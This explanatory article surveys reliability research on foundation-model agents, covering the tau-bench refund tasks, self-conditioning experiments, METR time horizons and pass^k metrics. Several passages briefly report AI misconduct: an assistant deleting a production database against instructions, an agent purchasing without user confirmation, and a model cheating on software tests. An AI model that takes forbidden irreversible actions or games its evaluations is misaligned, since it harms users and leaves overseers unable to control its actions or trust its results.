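# Trustworthy Interactive Decision-Making with Foundation Models

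## What it means for a model to act in a decision loop

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The best known are language models, which take in text and produce text, and many now take in images as well. At first, people mostly used them to get a single answer and then decided for themselves what to do with it. Companies increasingly connect these models to software that can act. The model's output may then be a command to search a database, edit a file or move money, and the result of the command becomes input for the model's next choice. This repeated cycle of observing, choosing an action and receiving the result is a decision loop. The software around the model, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and the code that runs the loop, is called the scaffold, and the model and scaffold together are called an agent. Researchers in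 trustworthy interactive decision-making study what would justify relying on such an agent.

When a customer wants to cancel a trip, an airline's agent might look up the booking, check the airline's policy, verify the customer's identity and issue a refund. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of work with a fictional airline that has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has a written policy and a set of software tools, and a second language model plays the customer. This airline asks only for a user ID, a reservation ID and a reason for cancelling. The identity check in the example comes from the benchmark's online shop, where the agent must first find the customer's account by email address, or by name and postcode. Because "policy" has a technical meaning in this field, "rulebook" is a clearer word for the airline's document.

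### The loop in symbols

Researchers usually describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only incomplete evidence of the state.

| Part | Symbol | Meaning | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | sₜ | Everything at step t that bears on what happens next | The database, plus what the customer wants and knows |
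| Observation | oₜ | The part of the state that reaches the agent | A booking record, or the customer's latest message |
| Action | aₜ | What the agent does | A tool call or a message |
| Transition | T | The probability of each next state, given the state and the action | The database changes; the customer replies |
| Reward | rₜ | A number that scores the step | 1 at the end for a correct outcome, otherwise 0 |
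| History | hₜ | All earlier observations and actions | The conversation and tool results so far |
| Policy | π | The rule that maps what the agent has seen to its next action | The model inside its scaffold |

*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig et al., 2022) writes the policy as π(aₜ | g, hₜ, oₜ), the probability of an action given the goal g, the history hₜ = {o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁} and the current observation oₜ. The policy needs the history because one observation is rarely enough to determine the right action. For example, a customer's "yes" authorises a cancellation if the agent's previous message described the cancellation, but not if it asked whether she was still online.

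A full run of the loop is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, Σ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, also give the probability of a trajectory for the simpler case in which the agent sees the whole state. With the reward terms left out, it is

p(trajectory) = μ(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

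where μ is the distribution of starting states. At the refund desk the goal, the history and the observation take the place of sₜ inside π. Only one factor in this product, π, belongs to the agent. The others belong to the customers who write in and to the systems behind the tools, so the same model can be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another.

Transitions at the refund desk depend on both the database and the customer. The database is deterministic, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect, but two customers with the same request will phrase it differently and reveal the details in a different order. In τ-bench, the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers also act, for instance by switching off airplane mode when the agent asks. Success rates fell by around 20% when agents had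 to guide a user through such steps instead of controlling every tool themselves.

The formalism is an idealisation. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024) note in *Foundation Agents as the Paradigm Shift for Decision Making* that stock markets, epidemics and poker do not fit the simple Markov model. Even a refund desk fits it better in a benchmark, where someone has written down the correct final database for every task, than at a real airline, where no such record exists.

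### Three routes from model to policy

**Prompting** leaves the model unchanged. The developer writes the task and rules into the system prompt, the text the model receives first, and adds a list of tools with a description of each. At every turn, if the model outputs a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool and appends the result to the model's input. Otherwise, it sends the model's text to the customer. Yao and colleagues built their airline agents this way, with the entire rulebook as the system prompt. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) used much the same arrangement two years later, with a short job description, fourteen airline tools and two tools for communicating with the customer.

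Prompts are easy to write and revise, but they don't force the output to obey the rules. To see how much the rulebook contributed, Yao and colleagues removed it. On the airline tasks, the success rate of GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models they tested, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5's rate fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, which suggests that the weaker model had hardly been using the rulebook.

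**Training on demonstrations** adjusts the numbers inside the model, called its weights. The developer collects trajectories of an expert doing the task and trains the model to assign a higher probability to the expert's action at each step. Formally, the developer minimises −Σ ln π(aₜ | g, hₜ, oₜ) over every step of every demonstration. This is called behavioural cloning, and it closely resembles next-word prediction, with actions in place of words.

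Li and colleagues used cloning to turn GPT-2, an early and small language model, into a policy for household chores in a simulator called VirtualHome. The expert it imitated was a planning program that had information the agent lacked. Starting from the pretrained language model improved task completion by 43.6% on new combinations of familiar things. For example, training might include goals with plates and goals with fridges, and the test would ask for a plate in the fridge. Surprisingly, it made little difference whether the inputs were English sentences or arbitrary codes, so the benefit did not depend on describing the task in words. Cloning gives the agent no experience of situations that the experts never got into. Transcripts from good refund clerks will contain few wrongly cancelled trips, and so few examples of how to put one right.

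**Reinforcement learning** replaces the expert with a score. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more probable. The aim is to maximise the expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the earlier reinforcement learning that developers used to align chatbots with human preferences. In that earlier work, an episode was one prompt and one response, so the sum had a single term. In a loop the sum has many terms, and an early action may determine a reward that arrives much later. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) gives the agent one reward between 0 and 1 after the last turn. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), whose tests include the airline tasks of τ²-bench, allows up to 30 turns and judges success by the final state. When the only reward comes at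 the end, the training algorithm has to determine which of perhaps 30 actions led to it.

What the reward covers also matters. In τ-bench, a run earns a reward of 1 if the final database matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can earn a 1 without asking the customer to confirm, even though the rulebook requires it. They designed this reward for testing, and a developer who used it for training would give the agent no incentive to ask.

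In practice, the three routes are combined. A developer typically pretrains a model on text, fine-tunes it on demonstrations and applies reinforcement learning, and then a company such as the airline adds a prompt. Liu and colleagues consider further fine-tuning necessary when the pretraining objective differs significantly from the task's. Predicting text and maximising return seem to differ in this way, though how much they differ in practice is disputed.

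### Why a sequence is harder to trust than an answer

A single answer is also a sequence. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Agent-R1* (2025) distinguishes this from a decision loop by how the next state is determined. While a model writes an answer, the next state is always the old text plus the new token. In a loop, other parties write part of the text, and the agent cannot know in advance what the customer or the database will return.

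The agent's own output, including its mistakes, also stays in the text. An agent that misreads an economy ticket as business class at step three will start step five from a history that records the ticket as business class. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the model then made more errors, though models that reason at length before answering were not affected.

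Feedback in a decision loop comes late. A reader can often check a single answer on the spot, but *SAPO* (2026) notes that in multi-turn training the reward is often sparse and arrives only when the episode ends. After deployment, the delay can be much longer. An airline might not discover an undeserved refund until an audit months later, if at all.

Some actions cannot be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. τ-bench includes a milder, more ordinary case, set in an online shop that permits one exchange per order. A customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but the agent submitted one item first, which used up the exchange and left the customer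 stuck with the other. Someone who dislikes a draft can ask for another, but a service agent usually gets one attempt per customer. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed, alongside the older pass@k, which needs only one success.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer is ill and wants a refund for a trip for two. She booked in economy four days ago, bought travel insurance and has not flown any part of the trip. Under τ-bench's rulebook, customers may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or when the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers may still cancel, but economy passengers need insurance and a covered reason, either health or weather, so this customer qualifies.

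The agent first calls a tool with her reservation number and receives the booking record. Even at this step, it can copy the number wrongly or make one up. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o made 0.46 calls per task with an ID that did not exist, and GPT-3.5 made 2.08. Most such calls presumably return an error message. A wrong number that does exist is worse, because the agent receives somebody else's booking with no sign of the mistake.

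The agent then has to apply the rules, which depend on a combination of the cabin, the booking time, the insurance, the unused flights and the reason for cancelling. The cancellation tool checks none of these, so it will process a refund that the rules forbid. The database does not record the reason for cancelling, so the agent has only the customer's word for it, and a customer who learns that illness qualifies may falsely claim to be ill.

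Then the agent verifies the customer's identity by matching her email address, or her name and postcode, to the profile. It can fail by skipping this check because she has a reservation number and sounds genuine. The shop's rulebook in τ-bench requires the check even when the customer supplies her user ID unprompted. The agent can also check too late, after it has told a stranger the travel dates.

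The last step is the refund. The agent must explain what it is about to do, get an explicit yes, and call the cancellation tool. The money then goes back to the original payment method in five to seven business days. The agent might mistake a vague "sounds good" for consent, promise that the money will arrive today, or offer a certificate for $100 per passenger, which the rulebook allows only for certain customers who complain about a flight the airline cancelled and ask for compensation.

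*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) uses the formal model to classify a wrong tool argument as an error in the action, a broken rule as an error in the transition, and an invented customer message as an error in the observation. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed GPT-4o runs from the online shop, they attributed 55% to wrong arguments or wrong information, 25% to wrong decisions, and 19% to requests that the agent only partly completed. They examined only runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, so their breakdown leaves out errors in runs that passed. For example, an agent that skips the identity check can still earn full marks if the customer is genuine, because the final database is correct, even though an impostor could have cancelled her trip in the same way.

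### Where the subject got its name

Li and colleagues used the phrase "interactive decision-making" in a paper title in 2022. The same year, *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gathered researchers around the broader theme. Yang and colleagues, several of whom had organised the workshop, published a survey under the same name in 2023. They argued that two research communities each lacked what the other had. People who trained foundation models had enormous datasets but little interaction, while people who worked on sequential decisions had interaction but usually trained from scratch, which took seven GPU-days of play for a single Atari game. The survey therefore focused on capability: learning from outside feedback, handling unfamiliar kinds of data such as robot actions, and planning over long stretches. Its chapter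 on open problems covers datasets, environments, better models and better decision-making.

A workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) on 3 August 2024 added "trustworthy" to the topic's name. Gu (2024) circulated the call for papers, *Trustworthy Interactive Decision-Making with Foundation Models Workshop*, for organisers at Virginia Tech, the University of Chicago and UC Berkeley. Four of its nine topics concern the people who use the system: interfaces for recommendation, trust and transparency in joint decisions, the elicitation of preferences and values, and explanations that foster appropriate reliance. The rest are open-world agents for decision support, uncertainty quantification, bias in embodied agents, robustness in interactive settings, and practices for responsible deployment. No topic is devoted to formal guarantees, though the call mentions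 safe reinforcement learning. The workshop took abstracts of up to four pages and had no archival proceedings, so its lasting contribution is mainly its name and list of topics.

Researchers now propose four sources of trust. Some expect it to come from better models, a view supported by Sinha and colleagues' argument that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes. Rabanser and colleagues hold that reliability is a separate property, and that its dimensions of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety need their own measurements. Others want guarantees from components outside the model that block forbidden actions whatever the model proposes. Still others think that trust depends on the people who work with the agent, and on what those people can see, check and overrule. These groups disagree on five questions: whether the risk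 of failure builds up with every step, whether a model trained to predict text chooses actions well, whether a model can tell when it is about to fail, whether failures are random errors or result from pursuing a wrong goal, and whether test results carry over to real use.

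## The view that more capable models will be reliable ones

People who expect trust to come from better models argue that agents usually have the knowledge and skill for each step of a task, but fail because the task has many steps. On this view, an agent handling a refund can usually read a booking, compare two dates and call the cancellation tool, but a slip at any step can spoil the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, makes the same observation about software work, where agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. If that is right, the remedy is a model that slips less often, and a company whose agent fails too often may only have to wait for the next model.

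In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues put this view in mathematical terms. Larger and larger training runs were producing smaller and smaller improvements on standard tests, so people asked whether the spending still made sense. Sinha and colleagues replied that many standard tests consist of short tasks, which don't show how much small gains matter on long ones.

### Small gains and long tasks

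Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that the model carries out a single step correctly. The argument makes two assumptions. Step accuracy is constant and independent, so p is the same at every step whatever happened at the others. The model also never corrects itself, so one error fails the whole task. A task of H steps then succeeds only if every step does, which has probability p × p × … × p = pᴴ. To find the longest task the model completes with a chosen success rate s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H ln(p) = ln(s), and so

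H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s = 0.5, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 0.999 gives about 693. On a test of single steps, the two models would score 99.0% and 99.9%, a difference few people would value much. On a 200-step task, the first would succeed 13% of the time and the second 82%.

When p is close to 1, the formula simplifies to H ≈ 0.693 / (1 − p) for a 50% success rate. The horizon is then inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Steady growth in the horizon can therefore look like stagnation on a short test. Doubling the horizon from 4 steps to 8 requires raising step accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, from 84.1% to 91.7%, while doubling it from 64 steps to 128 requires only about half a point.

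Pessimists have often used the same expression to argue the opposite. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 slide deck with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". For a fixed p below 1, pᴴ shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, so pessimists conclude that long tasks are out of reach. Sinha and colleagues instead let p rise. The algebra is correct in both cases, but the two sides disagree about whether p will keep improving.

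An airline would not let an agent that fails half the time handle its refunds. At the higher success rates a business would want, the formula gives shorter horizons. At a success rate of 99%, the model with a step accuracy of 0.999 has a horizon of only 10 steps. To reach 69 steps at that success rate, it could make no more than about one error in 6,900 steps.

### An experiment on execution alone

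Sinha and colleagues offered the formula as an illustration, then tested whether real models behave as it assumes. They distinguished planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). Critics had taken failures on long tasks as evidence that models cannot reason. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models often had the right plan but made mistakes following it, so they designed a task that needs no planning.

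The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7. The model needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary, and it doesn't have to plan because the words it is given determine each step.

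They ran two families of openly available models, Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Even so, more than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best of them, contained a mistake within 15 turns.

The formula gives a horizon of 15 turns for a constant step accuracy of about 95.5%, which is well short of near-perfect. The first assumption therefore fails. Accuracy on individual turns started high and declined during the run.

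Further tests narrowed down the cause of the errors. When the models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, they stayed nearly perfect over long runs. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly. They did worst when they had to both look up the numbers and keep the total. The models had trouble tracking a changing state while doing something else, which a refund agent has to do throughout a conversation.

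Larger models lasted for more turns, although the smaller ones could already do every step. This is the experiment's best evidence for the view, because it suggests that larger scale improves consistency as well as knowledge. The gains showed no sign of shrinking as model size increased, but Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit a general law because they had at most four sizes in a family. They also tested whether many attempts by a smaller model could substitute for size, but taking the majority answer from parallel attempts by Gemma3-12B improved its results only marginally.

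### Self-conditioning

The decline in accuracy has two plausible causes. The model's input gets longer with each turn, and models are known to perform worse on long inputs. Alternatively, the model's own mistakes, once they are in the input, make further mistakes more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Input length and mistakes increase together in an ordinary run, so we cannot tell from such a run which one causes the decline.

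The test with planted errors was designed to separate them. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model made the right change to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that inherited errors wouldn't be counted as new ones.

Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The history was equally long in each case, so the errors must have caused the additional loss.

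Greater size made models more accurate over long tasks but did not stop earlier errors from leading to new ones. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but they got worse as more errors were planted in it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from how developers train language models. Much of the training rewards the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a transcript full of wrong sums may be another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their input, which helps when the pattern is a set of worked examples but hurts when it is the model's own mistakes.

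Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models held their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards completing the task. Or it may have helped that the scaffold deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they had to work out each new turn independently.

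The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, but the answer matters to anyone building an agent. If training is responsible, a developer can get the benefit by choosing a better model, whereas if a clean input is responsible, the scaffold also contributes. There is evidence that the input plays a role. When the researchers showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, it lasted longer without any new training. That remedy suits a running sum, where the model needs only the last total, but a refund agent would do worse if it lost the customer's reason for cancelling.

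Instructions were much less effective. Asking the Gemma3 models to recheck their work helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window and their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the same request and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck. Prompting Gemma3 to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

### How far a model gets in a single turn

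Thinking also increased the amount of work a model could do in one go. Sinha and colleagues asked each model to sum a list of words and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words. Among the thinking models, the longest list was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. These results date from 2025 and are based on 20 to 50 runs per model, and the companies have since released stronger models.

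Under the formula, such scores may reflect only a small difference in step accuracy. At an 80% success rate, 432 steps corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.95%, and 2,176 steps to about 99.99%. A difference of about 0.04 percentage points in step accuracy therefore produces a fivefold difference in task length.

Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on a task like this as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A real agent chooses among many possible actions, some harder than others, and several plans may be correct. Their score also treats every mistake as final, whereas an agent that opens the wrong booking can often notice and look again. Because a model could in theory add up a list in parallel instead of step by step, they repeated the single-turn test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two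 matrices without written reasoning, and thinking helped substantially, as before.

The researchers also looked for self-conditioning outside the laboratory task by reading annotated failures from three established tests of agents. In their judgment, failures resembling self-conditioning made up about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks played through text). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The effect probably exists in realistic work, but these percentages are not a good estimate of its size, because they depend on the researchers' reading of each case and an agent may repeat itself for other reasons.

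### Measuring tasks in human time

METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Steps are a poor unit for comparing real tasks, because one step may be a keystroke and another a difficult decision. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete with 50% probability.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new measurements, explains how METR determines the length of its tasks. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt them. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, but METR uses estimates where it lacks reliable times. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about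 four hours.

The agent then attempts every task six times. In an earlier description of the method, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time the task takes a person, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the curve gives 0.8.

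A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows it well would often be quicker.

Near the horizon, a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model's horizon was then estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Consistent failure on identifiable tasks is easier for a company to handle than occasional failure on all of them, and the horizon alone does not distinguish the two.

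### The trend up to November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. This directly supports the view, since longer horizons came with fewer mistakes. It also suggests that the formula's second assumption is too pessimistic for recent agents, which recover from some of their errors.

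METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured. With the new estimates, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps the curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. At one doubling every four months, a 20% fall equals less than six weeks of progress, so the correction changed individual scores more than the overall trend.

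After the correction, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) listed horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The uncertainty had also grown. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available, which left little evidence of its upper limit.

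In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026). METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated runs in which it detected cheating (METR, 2026).

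METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

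Later that month, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far the trend depends on the human times. This reanalysis, posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for times that rest on few attempts or on none that succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but could not test for this bias.

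A factor of 2.3 is a little over one doubling, so a forecaster predicting when agents will manage week-long projects can tolerate an error of that size, which moves the date by only a few months. A company deciding what to delegate today needs to know how long a task agents can manage now as well as how fast that length is growing, and the evidence for the current length is weaker.

### What the view predicts

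METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR still expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. The view's central prediction about reliability is that agents will later succeed nearly every time at tasks they now complete half the time.

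The formula gives a rough idea of how much later. Under its assumptions, the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, or about six doublings behind. At four months per doubling, the wait would be about two years, and at seven months, about three and a half. Real agents may take longer. The formula puts the 80% horizon at nearly a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview are about 4 hours for the 80% horizon and at least 16 for the 50% horizon, a ratio of a quarter or less. The estimate also assumes a constant risk of failure at each step, which studies of hazard rates have tested.

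Some forecasters extend the trend much further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says that agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a faster scenario in 2025, in which models complete software tasks of several months by late 2026 and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has estimated the task length for the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours.

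*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which reports these last two forecasts, disputes that such numbers describe real work. Using internal company data, it estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

OpenAI's own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support the view. The estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Such fast improvement on ordinary work fits the view, although researchers may also have become better at choosing and describing tasks for agents. Progress was uneven across kinds of work, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing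 the code that serves models to users.

Reinforcement learning offers one explanation for both the speed and the unevenness. Behavioural cloning gives a model no practice with mistakes, and a similar problem in text generation is called exposure bias. Sinha and colleagues credit Ranzato and colleagues with suggesting in 2015 that reinforcement learning could address this by teaching a model to correct its mistakes instead of adding to them. If this explains why thinking models resist self-conditioning, more such training should produce agents that recover better over long tasks.

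The prediction that more capable models will be reliable is strongest where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. At a refund desk, software can check whether the right reservation was cancelled, but it is harder to score whether the customer understood what she was agreeing to.

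Differences between domains also limit the prediction. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed widely. An airline therefore cannot infer its refund agent's reliability from results on software tasks, even if it can reasonably expect the agent to improve.

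METR's researchers also list ways in which their tasks are easier than real ones, and Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the measure. Every task has a solution that a computer can score, none involves other autonomous agents, and very few penalize mistakes. An agent can therefore do well by trial and error. Someone debugging a program can work that way, but a refund agent often cannot. This gives some support to the reply from Rabanser and colleagues that reliability is not redundant with capability.

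## The view that reliability is a separate property and must be measured as one

People who treat reliability as a separate property argue that accuracy, the share of tasks completed correctly, doesn't show which tasks fail. An airline's agent might handle 80% of refund requests correctly. If all the failures are group bookings, the airline can send those to a person, but if they are random, it has to check every request. Proponents also argue that a more capable model may still fail unpredictably, so researchers must measure reliability directly. They have good evidence that accuracy leaves out information companies need. Their evidence that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy is weaker, because much of it depends on how they construct the scores.

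### A customer who makes the same request many times

To test a service agent repeatedly, researchers need a customer who brings the same problem each time. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate such customers. Each task gives the customer private instructions with a name, a goal and some preferences. In one online shop task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

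The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The agent sees the rulebook and the tool results but not the customer's instructions, so it has to ask what the customer wants. It may take up to 30 actions. In the Davis task, it succeeds if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

This scoring works only if each task has one correct outcome. A customer with no stated payment preference might choose a card in one run and a voucher in the next, and both would be right. Yao and colleagues therefore ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each of the 115 shop tasks and inspected those where it rarely or never succeeded. Some faults remained, and when they later examined 40 failed runs by GPT-4o, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions.

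### The chance that every run succeeds

The older measure, pass@k, comes from code generation, where a programmer can have a model write ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. An agent issuing a refund can't make several attempts and keep one that works, so pass^k requires all k runs to succeed.

If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the unbiased estimates for that task are

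pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. "Unbiased" means that the estimates would be right on average if researchers repeated the whole test many times. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 runs. Three of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2, the estimated chance that two runs both succeed, is 0.30. Squaring the success rate of 0.6 gives 0.36, which is too high because it allows a successful run to be paired with itself. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2, the estimated chance that at least one of two runs succeeds, is 0.90. These results are excellent for a programmer who needs only one of the two runs to succeed, but poor for an airline that needs both.

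In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task eight times out of eight, was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 61.2% if it had always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest, and about 2% if it had a 61.2% chance on every task. The actual figure was between these, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. METR later found a similar mixture in GPT-5's results on software tasks.

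### Lessons from aircraft and reactors

Engineers in other fields mean more by reliability than repeated success. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically and aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator sets response times for reactor computers and has modelled thousands of ways a plant might fail.

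The Princeton team found four concerns that recur across these industries. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, which the team measures through calibration and discrimination. Safety here means only how often the system breaks its constraints and how much harm results. The team divided these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

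Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't use this definition because they think nobody can yet specify its terms for agents in general. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may also encounter web pages, tools and requests that no designer listed in advance. The researchers therefore call their metrics a working operationalization and hope that a more formal treatment will follow. An airline's refund agent may fit the classical definition better than a general assistant, because the airline has a fixed set of tools and years of records showing what customers ask for.

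### Scoring consistency

The main consistency metric concerns outcomes. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), and its largest possible value is 0.25, at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

For an agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs, p is 0.8 and the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Outcome consistency is the average of this score over all tasks.

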